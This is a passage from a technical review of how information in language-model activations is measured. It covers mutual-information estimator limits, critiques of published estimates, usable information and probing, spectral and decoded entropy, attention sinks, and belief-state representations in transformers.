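The proof relies on the difficulty of telling two distributions apart from a sample. Suppose that a sample of size N contains many rare items, none of which occurs twice. It could easily come from a distribution over an astronomical number of items, but also from one over only some multiple of N² items, just as a small group of people often has no shared birthday. The second distribution has an entropy of at most 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information has to hold for both distributions, so it cannot exceed 2 ln N plus a constant either.

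For N = 300,000, the general limit is 43.6 bits and the limit for the Donsker–Varadhan form is 18.2 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the same difficulty in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the information to be certified.

Estimators can give higher values if they assume more about the distribution or give up the guarantee of a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee. They fit one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can err in either direction. With 128 pairs per training step, on artificial Gaussian data with a true value of 153 bits, this method estimated 150 bits, MINE 50 and InfoNCE 7, its maximum for that number of pairs. The experimenters tuned all three methods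 using the true value, which isn't available for real data. On real text, McAllester and Stratos's method estimated 120 bits shared between related news articles and −2.4 bits between randomly paired ones. It depends on a good probability model, which exists for text but has to be built from scratch for activations.

### A study with impossible values

The limit is directly relevant to *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). They estimated how much information an activation shares with the one at the same position in the next layer, I(h(t, l); h(t, l+1)), and compared tokens in context with the same tokens on their own. They interpret a larger difference as a better grasp of meaning. For Google's Gemma model on question-and-answer text, the estimate rose from 10.53 at the first token of a sentence to 22.41 at the last, and it reached 25.54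 on a second dataset. Without context, it stayed near 10 at every position.

The estimator is a MINE-type critic trained on about 300,000 sequences. Its formula converts the estimate to bits, and the first of 25 country names scores 4.69, close to log₂ 25 = 4.64. The units may be inconsistent, however, because the first of 16 animal names scores 2.83, closer to ln 16 = 2.77 than to log₂ 16 = 4.

If 22.41 is in bits, it is below the general limit of 43.6, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But it is above 18.2, the most that a Donsker–Varadhan bound could guarantee from this sample. The true value might be higher, because in lossless layers it equals the entropy of the prefix, and eight tokens of varied text could easily have more than 22 bits.

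The study's artificial tasks allow a firmer check. One of them uses every ordered list of four different countries out of 25, which makes 303,600 lists. The number of possible lists limits the information at each step, as compared here with the estimates for GPT-2 XL:

| Countries so far | Largest possible value in bits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 9.23 | 9.46 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 15.32 |
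| 4 | 18.21 | 28.44 |

For another model, OpenLlama, the estimate reaches 85.61 at the final comma. These values cannot be mutual information, because an activation that depends only on the list can share at most 18.21 bits with any variable.

The training procedure is a likely explanation. In the published algorithm, Chen and colleagues shuffle the activations once to create mismatched pairs, train the critic on the same pairs for up to 10,000 rounds and keep the highest estimate. If the critic memorises which pairs match, it can keep widening the gap between the scores of matched and mismatched pairs, which raises the estimate. Testing the critic on new mismatched pairs and held-out texts would reveal this memorisation.

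The estimates also depend on word order in a way that exact mutual information would not. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the estimate late in the sentence from 17.27 to 11.55. Shuffling cannot lower the entropy of a whole sentence, so in a lossless layer the exact value should not have dropped much, if at all. The estimates may reflect how easily the critic can match activations between layers, which could still be related to meaning but is not a count of bits.

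### An audit of neural critics

Critics can also miss most of the information even when the true amount is far below the log N limit. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) audited their own group's earlier work on protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids. The audited models are not autoregressive, so the results are evidence about the estimators but don't bear directly on autoregressive language models.

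The earlier study used MINE to test whether the model ESM-2 loses information about interactions between three or four mutations faster across layers than information about one or two. It reported a difference of −0.107 in the fraction retained. A replication with the same code, data and random seeds found −0.017. The result ranged from −0.011 to +0.015 depending on how the group formed the mismatched pairs.

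In one case, the original run estimated −0.09 bits and the replication estimated 0.90 bits. The group reran the same code on two computers with different graphics processors. One computer reproduced the first estimate exactly and the other reproduced the second. The computers also differed in other ways, so the processors may not have caused the discrepancy.

The choice of mismatched pairs affected the estimate even when the critic had finished training. For all three types of critic compared, making the pairs by shifting the list of partners a few places gave only 70–74% of the value that two other pairing methods gave. Part of the original instability came from the summary statistic, which divided the last layer's estimate by the highest of 31 noisy estimates. When the statistic was a plain difference between averages, its sign stayed the same across three seeds for MINE and two variants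 with capped scores, but not for InfoNCE.

Stable estimates were still inaccurate in a test with a known answer. The group hid a signal of 0.85 bits along a single direction in artificial noise vectors, using 7,352 training examples and vectors of 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions to match two other protein models. Critics that were not given the direction recovered only 0.10–0.27 bits. A critic given the true direction recovered 98.7% of the information at 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% at 5,120. Giving it the direction also reduced its input to a single number, so the experiment does not separate the difficulty of finding the direction from the effect of having many input dimensions. The log N limit does not explain the low estimates, since even its stricter form is 12.8 bits for a sample of this size.

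Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also used ridge regression, a form of linear prediction. It has a direct solution with no random training, so it gives the same answer every time, but it can only find linear relationships. Ridge regression on ESM-2's activations explained 98% of the variance in the effects of single mutations and 82% of the variance in the four-way interactions, on held-out data.

### Usable information

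Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn such a restriction into a definition. They begin with a predictive family V, a set of functions that take X, or no input at all, and return a probability distribution over Y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of log₂( 1 / f[X](Y) ) over all f in V

H_V(Y) = the same, with no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

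The family V must allow its members to ignore X, which ensures that V-information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative on a single example, when the input makes the prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals the variance that linear regression explains, up to a constant. In that case, as with ridge regression, the result measures variance, not bits.

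Unlike mutual information, V-information is asymmetric. If Y is a function of X that is easy to compute but hard to invert, X can be useful for predicting Y while Y is nearly useless for predicting X.

It can also increase through computation. Suppose attention has brought two independent fair bits, a and b, into the same column, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. A linear classifier that sees a and b gets no usable information, because its best prediction is always fifty-fifty. Now let an MLP unit add the product a · b to the activation. Since

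Y = a + b − 2 · a · b

the same kind of classifier can now predict Y perfectly, and the usable information has risen from zero to one bit. The Shannon information about Y was one bit all along. In a lossless model, Shannon information about the text stays constant from the first layer up, whereas usable information can rise or fall at every layer.

Computation can increase V-information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that the inequality still holds, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is over wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information but not necessarily for V-information.

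V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of predictors with limited complexity and bounded losses, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. V-information avoids the log N limit, which applies to guarantees about all possible dependence, because it measures only the dependence that a chosen family can detect.

### Conditional probing

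Researchers had been training small classifiers, called probes, on activations long before this definition. A probe that predicts the part of speech of a word from its activation gives an estimate of V-information, if its score is the average log loss. The usual practice is to compare it with a baseline, such as a probe that sees only the word's embedding:

I_V(activation → Y) − I_V(baseline → Y)

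Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, noticed a flaw in this subtraction. An activation might contain exactly what the embedding lacks, for example that "run" is a noun in a particular sentence, while having lost the more obvious facts about the word. It would then score below the baseline. Their alternative gives the baseline B to both probes:

I_V(activation → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, activation)

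In practice, one probe receives the embedding and the activation side by side, and the other receives the embedding and a row of zeros.

The correction changed some conclusions about how information varies with depth. In RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text in both directions, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding faded, while the part from context lasted much deeper into the network. In the older ELMo network, the correction reduced the drop in part-of-speech information between the two upper layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It did not change the trend for names or sentiment.

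The same method works across positions. The baseline probe receives the activation at position t, and a second probe also receives the activation at an earlier position s. Comparing the two shows how much information the earlier activation adds for the chosen family of probes.

### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

The choice of family affects the estimate, as the example with two bits shows. With a linear family, the estimated information in a and b was zero, but with a family that included products, it would have been one bit. Hewitt and colleagues regard the family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes information, to be justified by reasons from outside the theory. They review arguments for simple probes, for complex ones and for testing several levels of complexity, without endorsing a single correct choice. Allowing all functions is not neutral, because the measure then becomes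 Shannon information, which is the same for trained and untrained lossless networks.

The model's architecture can guide the choice of probe family. An attention head applies a matrix to what it copies from another token position, so linear probes are a reasonable stand-in for what a head can fetch in one step. A small MLP is a better stand-in for what a layer could then compute from the result. Both families can still overestimate what the model extracts, because the probe learns its own matrix from labelled examples, while the model's matrices may ignore the direction that the probe relies on.

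The description of a linear probe should also state any limit on its weights. Without a limit, the probe can amplify a very faint direction in an activation and count its information in full, which brings back one of the problems of exact mutual information. Xu and colleagues limit the size of the weights in their guarantee for linear predictors, and the penalty in ridge regression has a similar effect. These limits make the result depend on the scale of the activations again, so comparisons between layers or positions need to use the same family of probes and treat scale in the same way. A pattern is more convincing if it holds for several families than if it appears only with a particular probe.

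### Checks for a credible estimate

The first check is a shuffled null, which pairs each X with the Y of a different text at the same two positions. This removes all real dependence between X and Y but keeps everything else about the data, so the estimate on shuffled pairs is the estimator's error floor. A neural critic or probe must be trained separately on the shuffled data, because it may fit chance patterns or memorise pairs. The final score should come from held-out texts. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend trying at least two methods of forming mismatched pairs, because the choice of method changed the results in the protein audit.

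A shuffled null cannot show whether an estimator would detect real information, so the second check is a synthetic channel where the true amount of information is known. The channel should have the same dimension and sample size as the activations and a signal of similar strength. In the audit, InfoNCE recovered a strong artificial signal at ESM-2's dimension, but its results on the weaker real signal were inconsistent in sign.

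Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much of a result comes from training. The audit's checklist sets a minimum of three independent replications before reporting the direction of an effect. Agreement between seeds is necessary but not sufficient, because the critics in the synthetic test gave similar estimates that missed most of the signal.

Finally, the estimate should level off as the sample grows. Running the estimator on, say, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 texts checks this, and takes little extra compute once the activations are available. Upward bias from counting shrinks as texts are added, so the estimate falls, while a critic that is still learning to find the signal makes it rise. An estimate that gains one bit each time the sample doubles is following log₂ N, so it reflects the number of texts instead of the information in the activations.

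## How much information the activation at one position holds

Researchers use the word "entropy" for at least three properties of activations, which can take very different values for the same model and text.

| Quantity | What goes into it | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over texts | One position and layer, across many texts | The activation is the same in every text |
| Spectral entropy | All positions at one layer, within one text | All the activations lie along one line |
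| Decoded entropy | One position and layer, within one text | The activation decodes to a single certain next token |

A small example with eight equally likely two-token texts shows how much they can differ. The first token is always the same start marker, and its activation in some layer is (100, 0, 0). The second token differs from text to text, and its activation is (0, cos φ, sin φ), where φ is a different one of eight evenly spaced angles for each text. The vocabulary has four entries, and the model's final matrix computes their scores from only the first number in the activation.

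At position 2, the entropy over texts is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The decoded entropy is 2 bits, because the first number is zero and all four entries get the same score. The spectral entropy of each text is 0.0015 bits, because the start marker's activation is 100 times as long as the other one. If the start marker's activation had length 1 instead, the spectral entropy would rise to 1 bit and the other two entropies would stay the same.

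Of the three entropies, only entropy over texts measures how much information a position holds in Shannon's sense. Decoded entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and spectral entropy describes the geometry of a set of vectors and involves no random variable.

### Estimating entropy over texts with a binary autoencoder

Counting can't measure entropy over texts in a realistic corpus, because almost every long prefix occurs only once and the estimate then reflects only the sample size. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, replaced each activation with a string of bits and estimated the entropy of the string. Their method has five steps:

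1. Multiply the activation by a learned matrix that turns its d numbers into 4d numbers. Llama 3.2-1B has activations of 2,048 numbers, so this gives 8,192.
2. Replace each negative number with 0 and every other number with 1.
3. Multiply the resulting bits by a second learned matrix and add a fixed vector, to reconstruct the original activation.
4. Train both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error plus two small penalties, one for the entropy of the bits across a batch of 512 activations and one for correlations between bits.
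5. After training, encode the whole sample, find the fraction q(i) of activations for which bit i is 1, and add up the entropies of the bits:

Ĥ = Σ [ q(i) · log₂(1/q(i)) + (1 − q(i)) · log₂(1/(1 − q(i))) ]

To validate the method, Cho and colleagues made artificial vectors with a known entropy. They chose r perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, tossed a coin for each direction, and added up the directions that came up heads. The entropy of such a vector is r bits. With 65,536 vectors and values of r up to 512, the estimates were close to r. Without the two penalties they were clearly too high. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the second term, and would count a fair coin as half a bit. The match with r suggests that the code includes it.)

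Counting how often each vector occurs in a sample of 65,536 could give an entropy estimate of at most 16 bits. The autoencoder's estimate can reach 512 bits because step 5 adds the entropies of the individual bits as if they were independent. This is correct for separate coin tosses but may be wrong for real activations, since the penalty only discourages correlations between pairs of bits. For example, if two bits are fair and independent, and a third is 1 only when they differ, no pair is correlated, but the sum is three bits when the true entropy is two. The estimate can also be too low, because the code omits anything that the reconstruction misses.

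### Does each layer have a fixed bandwidth?

Cho and colleagues applied the method to 262,144 texts from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, each at least 1,024 tokens long. They recorded Llama 3.2-1B's activations at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position. In each layer, the estimated entropy rose with position and then levelled off. The estimates for deeper layers levelled off later and at higher values, but every estimate stayed below 700 bits.

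They conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. On this view, every layer has an implicit context window, which is wider in deeper layers.

That conclusion conflicts with injectivity if it refers to exact information. Every lossless layer has the same exact entropy as the prefix, which keeps rising as long as the next token is uncertain. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that uncertainty about upcoming text keeps falling as the context grows to 10,000 characters, so later tokens add less entropy than earlier ones. But even if each token added only one bit, a prefix of 1,024 tokens would have 1,024 bits. The ceiling in the experiment is below 700 bits and differs between layers, so it can't be the exact entropy.

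The ceiling could come from the autoencoder's training objective rather than directly from its size, since its code has room for 8,192 bits. A faint trace of a token from 900 positions earlier barely affects the reconstruction error, while every additional varying bit adds a penalty, so leaving the trace out can lower the training loss. The size of the code also depends on how heavily the penalties are weighted. In a separate data compression test, Cho and colleagues reduced that weight to a hundredth of its original value, and the storage needed for a set of layer-14 activations, including the autoencoder itself, rose from 178 to 270 megabytes. Repeating the position experiment with several penalty weights would show whether the ceiling depends on them.

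Vector length may explain part of the difference between layers. Activations get longer with depth, as von Strauss found, and longer vectors produce larger reconstruction errors. If the penalties stay fixed, training then puts more weight on accuracy relative to saving bits.

Another test by Cho and colleagues could separate information lost by the model from information lost by the autoencoder. They gave Llama sequences of r tokens, each chosen at random from the same two tokens, so that the prefix had exactly r bits of entropy. They expected layer 12 to contain at most r bits, and their estimates stayed within that limit. If layer 12 is lossless, it contains exactly r bits, and any shortfall in the estimate is information that the autoencoder missed.

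A weaker version of the bandwidth claim is compatible with injectivity. The prominent features of an activation may vary in only a limited number of ways, though this number may be larger in deeper layers. Such a limit could affect the model's computation, because later layers can probably use prominent features more easily than faint ones.

The same distinction applies to Cho and colleagues' second experiment, on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained zero to eight film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one. The activations came from the final colon, just before the model's answer. With more examples, the answers became more accurate and the estimated entropy fell, even though the prompts were longer. Cho and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works by removing information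 irrelevant to the task.

The exact entropy should have risen, because each randomly chosen example adds to the entropy of the prompt. The fall in the estimates means the activations became more alike in their prominent features. Length alone is an unlikely cause, since the estimates rose with length in ordinary text. The repeated format might be a cause, and prompts with the same layout but random labels would help test this.

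### Information about particular tokens

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, an early study, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) examined how much of an activation's information concerns the current token and how this changes with depth. They trained the same architecture on translation, ordinary next-token prediction and masked prediction, in which the model fills in tokens hidden or replaced at random. They collected activations for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the activations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between cluster and token by counting.

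In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. Information about the current token fell much less steeply in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues attribute the recovery to information from the surrounding tokens.

The exact information about the current token can't fall between lossless layers, so the measured decline reflects a change in how the activations clustered. In the lower layers of the next-token model, activations for the same token tended to share clusters, while in the upper layers activations with similar predictions did so more often. Counting bias probably doesn't explain the decline, because it tends to be larger where dependence is weaker and so would have made the decline look smaller. Voita and colleagues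 warned that such estimates are difficult and checked their findings with correlation methods.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended this kind of analysis to large models and followed it through training. Their estimator replaces clusters with random reference points. It scales every activation to length one, measures its similarity to each of n random directions, and uses a softmax to divide it among them, with more weight on closer directions. Averaging these weights over texts and positions gives a distribution ẑ for each layer. Its entropy, divided by the maximum log n, lies between 0 and 1. Information about a label X, such as the current token, is then

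I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) · H(Z | X = x)

where H is this normalised entropy, averaged over layers. The result is a relative score, not a number of bits. Conklin and colleagues use it for comparisons on a fixed sample and don't claim that it equals the true information.

They applied the estimator to 10,000 web texts and to checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo2, a family of open models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose early in training. Information about the preceding text then slowly fell, starting around when next-token prediction began to improve more slowly. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but in the 1-billion-parameter model, information about the preceding text did not fall in the later phase. The pattern in the two larger models resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in small networks.

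Conklin and colleagues also used longer labels, which combined the current token with the one, two or three tokens before it. Labels of up to four tokens accounted for most of the measured information. In the larger models, the current token alone accounted for a smaller share of the information, and its context for a larger share. The scores are averages over positions, so they don't measure whether this balance shifts between the start and end of a text.

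The claim that training approaches "optimal" compression is less secure. Conklin and colleagues compare each model with the line where an activation contains as much information about the following text as about the preceding text, X. They derive this limit from the data-processing inequality, which requires X to include everything the activation depends on. If X is only the current token, the activation can also depend on earlier tokens, so it may contain more information about the next token than about the current one. The line is then not a true limit, and a model's distance from it only reflects the ratio of the two scores.

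The ratio may still be useful. Across 47 open models, the ratio for single tokens correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while information about the following token alone correlated at 0.08. As in Cho and colleagues' experiments, "forgetting" here means that activations for different inputs point in more similar directions, not that the inputs are lost.

### Spectral entropy within one text

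Spectral entropy needs only one text. Put the dot products between all pairs of its T activations at one layer into a T × T matrix K, and let λ(1), λ(2), … be the eigenvalues of K. They show how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p(i) that add up to one. The matrix-based Rényi entropy of order α is

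S(α) = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ p(i)^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's entropy formula, with shares in place of probabilities.

For two unit vectors with dot product c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. Perpendicular vectors have c = 0, shares of ½ each, and a spectral entropy of 1 bit. If c = 0.6, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits for α → 1 or 0.56 bits for α = 2. Identical vectors have an entropy of zero. If the vectors are perpendicular but one is 100 times as long as the other, the shares are 10,000/10,001 and 1/10,001, which gives the 0.0015 bits in the example with eight texts.

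Stretching one of the vectors leaves Shannon information unchanged, but it can eliminate almost all of the spectral entropy.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured this quantity under the name "prompt entropy". In Pythia, a family of autoregressive transformers, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip was deeper in larger models and developed during training. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout its layers. An autoregressive image model had a similar dip, but four other image models did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training creates an information bottleneck in the middle of the network.

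They linked the dip to how useful the activations are. On 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, activations from some middle layer nearly always did better than those from the last layer, by 2–16% on average. They attribute this to the middle layers discarding noise and keeping the content that matters.

The same group also defined "dataset entropy", the spectral entropy of the average activations for each prompt. They present it as an upper limit on the mutual information between inputs and activations. The example with eight texts is a counterexample, because the eight averages are all different and so share 3 bits with the choice of text, but their spectral entropy is below 0.002 bits.

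### Attention sinks and compression valleys

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for the dip in the middle layers, based on the first position. Many models put a start marker there, before every text. In the middle layers, the marker's activation can grow to thousands of times the usual length, which is called a massive activation. Many attention heads also give most of their weight to this position, making it an attention sink, although the marker holds no information about the text.

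Let M be the squared length of the first activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The eigenvalues of K add up to M + R. The largest eigenvalue is at least M, because the first activation alone contributes that much along its own direction. Its share is therefore at least

p(1) ≥ M / (M + R)

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound that also accounts for how closely the other activations align with the largest one. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, measured in units of the squared length of one of the other activations. The largest share is then at least 99.9%, and the spectral entropy is at most about 0.02 bits, out of a possible 10.

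This calculation holds whatever the other 999 activations are, even if they point in 999 different directions and determine every word of the text. Leaving the first position out of K would let the spectral entropy reflect their variety again. The start marker's activation has zero entropy over texts because it depends only on a token that never changes. It therefore holds no information about the text, yet it can determine almost the entire spectral entropy. Its length also has little direct effect on later layers, which rescale each column before using it.

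Measurements in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters fit this account. On school mathematics problems, spectral entropy fell sharply at the layers where the length of the start marker's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Attention sinks appeared at the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in this length and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the start marker in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not form, and the normalised spectral entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink at that position fell from at least 85% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and only removing every stage eliminated the drop in entropy.

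Massive activations are less strictly linked to attention sinks than to spectral entropy, where the link follows mathematically from vector length. In some models, sinks persisted after the intervention restored the spectral entropy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tracks massive activations and sinks separately because an earlier experiment reduced the activations without reducing the sinks.

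Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go further and propose that models mix information between positions in early layers, compress it in middle layers, and refine it for prediction in late ones. Sinks are relevant to the mixing part because a head that attends mainly to the start marker copies almost nothing into the current column, so it moves little information between positions. The compression part needs evidence beyond the dip, since one long vector is enough to produce it.

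Task performance gives mixed support. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that simple classifiers worked best on activations from 25–75% of the way through the network, where spectral entropy was low, while next-token predictions kept improving until the final layer. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on tasks involving meaning was weak near the entropy minimum, where the activations depended most on the particular words used. The activations separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

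The dip also appears in newer models and depends on the architecture. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports high, then low, then high spectral entropy across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), a standard model's normalised spectral entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. A model with narrower middle layers avoided this collapse even though its activations there had fewer dimensions, so spectral entropy is a poor guide to how much information a layer can hold.

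### Entropy of the decoded prediction

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix and softmax to an activation from any layer, as if the activation came from the last layer. This gives a provisional next-token distribution p(t, l) for position t and layer l. The entropy of this distribution, H(p(t, l)), is called the decoded entropy.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025) calculated this value after every layer for each token a model generated, and used the resulting list as a profile of the computation. They compared nine models from the GPT, Gemma and Llama families on a prompt for a short essay about entropy. In GPT models the entropy began high and fell smoothly. In Gemma models it began low, rose in the middle layers and fell again near the output. Llama models had a steeper rise and a longer plateau. Models of different sizes within a family had similar profiles when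 plotted against relative depth.

The profiles also helped to identify which task a model was doing. Ali and colleagues asked six models to continue a story, count its words, or name its subject or moral. A classifier that compared each profile with its nearest neighbours scored between 94.8 and 98.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But each task had only two wordings and required a different kind of answer, so the profiles may reflect the form of the prompt or the answer as much as the type of computation.

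Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, extended the method across token positions in three sizes of GPT-2. They averaged the decoded entropy over many texts for each position and layer. Both the entropy and the rate of wrong predictions fell at later positions, because the model has more context there. The error rate also fell steadily from layer to layer. The entropy fell across layers too, but rose slightly in the last layers of the two larger models. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that these layers may allow for a wider range of plausible continuations.

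Alternatively, the lens may misrepresent the earlier layers. Training fits the final matrix to the last layer only, so a sharp distribution from an earlier layer may be overconfident. The length of the activation vector can also affect the entropy. If a vocabulary has two tokens with scores of 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.84 bits. Doubling the activation doubles the scores and lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits, although the preferred token is the same. The formulas in both studies apply the final matrix without rescaling the activation. If the code does the same, some differences between layers may come from length alone.

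In the last layer, decoded entropy has a precise relationship with entropy over texts. When a model generates the text itself, the chain rule gives

H(x(1), …, x(t+1)) = H(x(1), …, x(t)) + average of H(p(t, L))

In a lossless layer, the two prefix entropies equal the entropies of the activations at positions t + 1 and t, taken over texts. The average decoded entropy at position t therefore equals the information that the next position adds. If it falls from 5 bits early in a text to 3 bits later, each activation still holds more information than the one before it, but the total grows by 3 bits per token instead of 5.

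## What a position must carry to predict the future

A lossless activation determines its entire prefix, but a prediction rarely depends on all of it. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction for stochastic processes, provides measures of the part that matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, define predictive information, also called excess entropy, as the mutual information between the whole past of a process and its whole future:

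E = I(past; future)

A related measure, the statistical complexity C, is the entropy of the past's causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Knowing the causal state therefore allows predictions as good as knowing the whole past. Any summary of the past that allows equally good predictions must distinguish all the causal states, so it holds at least C bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that E is never larger than C.

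### The golden mean process

A simple source of 0s and 1s, the golden mean process, shows how far these quantities can differ from what a position stores. In this process a 1 always follows a 0, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. Every 0 comes after a 1, and half of all 1s have a 0 after them, so 0s are half as common as 1s. One third of the symbols are therefore 0s, and the entropy of a single symbol is

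⅓ · log₂ 3 + ⅔ · log₂ 1.5 = 0.9183 bits

The next symbol is certain after a 0 and has an entropy of one bit after a 1. On average, someone who knows the past is left with

⅓ · 0 + ⅔ · 1 = 0.6667 bits

The values at position 10 follow from these two numbers:

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, as stored by a lossless activation | 0.9183 + 9 · 0.6667 | 6.918 |
| Causal state (statistical complexity) | entropy of the last symbol | 0.918 |
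| Shared by past and future (predictive information) | 0.9183 − 0.6667 | 0.252 |

The causal state is the last symbol, because once that symbol is known, earlier ones don't help predict what comes next. For the same reason, the past and the future share only the information that the last symbol contains about the next one. By position 100, a lossless activation stores 66.9 bits, while the entropy of the causal state and the predictive information are unchanged. Crutchfield and Feldman give the same figures for the single-symbol entropy and the predictive information in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*.

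A predictor has to keep 0.918 bits to make use of 0.252 bits because the future only partly reveals the causal state. If the next symbol is a 0, the last symbol must have been a 1, but if the next symbol is a 1, the last symbol is equally likely to have been either, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The next symbol is a 1 two thirds of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.667 bits, which is the gap between C and E. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) calls this gap crypticity.

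The gap depends on the source. In the even process, 1s come only in runs of even length. This process has the same statistical complexity and uncertainty per symbol as the golden mean process, but *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) derives a predictive information of 0.918 bits for it, so the gap is zero. An observer can work out the current state from the future by counting the 1s before the next 0.

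Mutual information with the future is therefore a poor measure of how much a position stores. In the golden mean process, an activation shares 0.252 bits with the future symbols whether it encodes all ten symbols of its prefix or only the last one.

### Belief states

In the golden mean process, the last symbol determines the causal state, but with most sources an observer remains uncertain about the source's state. A hidden Markov model generates tokens as it moves among states that the observer never sees. These hidden states belong to the source of the data, not the network. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over these hidden states given the tokens so far.

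Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, starting in hidden state i, moves to state j and produces token x. After seeing x, the observer's new belief state is

η′ = η · T(x) / (sum of the entries of η · T(x))

This is Bayes' rule, applied once per token.

The Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C, makes a good example. In one version, the source stays in its hidden state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with equal probabilities has these belief states:

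- after A: (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)
- after A, A: (0.975, 0.013, 0.013)
- after A, B: (0.355, 0.593, 0.052)

The observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. Its probabilities for the three states add up to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points possible under Mess3 form a fractal. The number of points a perfect predictor must distinguish grows without limit as prefixes get longer, even though the past and future share at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the entropy of the hidden state.

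Belief states can also differ while giving the same probabilities for the next token. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 1, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" alike would predict the next token just as well, but would predict the following one less accurately.

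A recurrent network, which passes a single state from one token to the next, must therefore keep such distinctions to predict well. A transformer doesn't have to keep them all in every column, because attention at later positions can read earlier columns again. Training to predict the next token therefore doesn't by itself force each column to contain the full belief state, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

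### Finding belief states in activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on the version of Mess3 described above. They trained a transformer with four layers and activations of 64 numbers to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten. The network saw only tokens, never hidden states. They then ran it on every possible input, recorded the activation a before the final matrix, and calculated the true belief state b for each prefix. Linear regression supplied the matrix W and vector c that best fit

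b ≈ W · a + c

The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which means a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. The mean squared error fell to 0.0003 when the group used activations after the last rescaling step.

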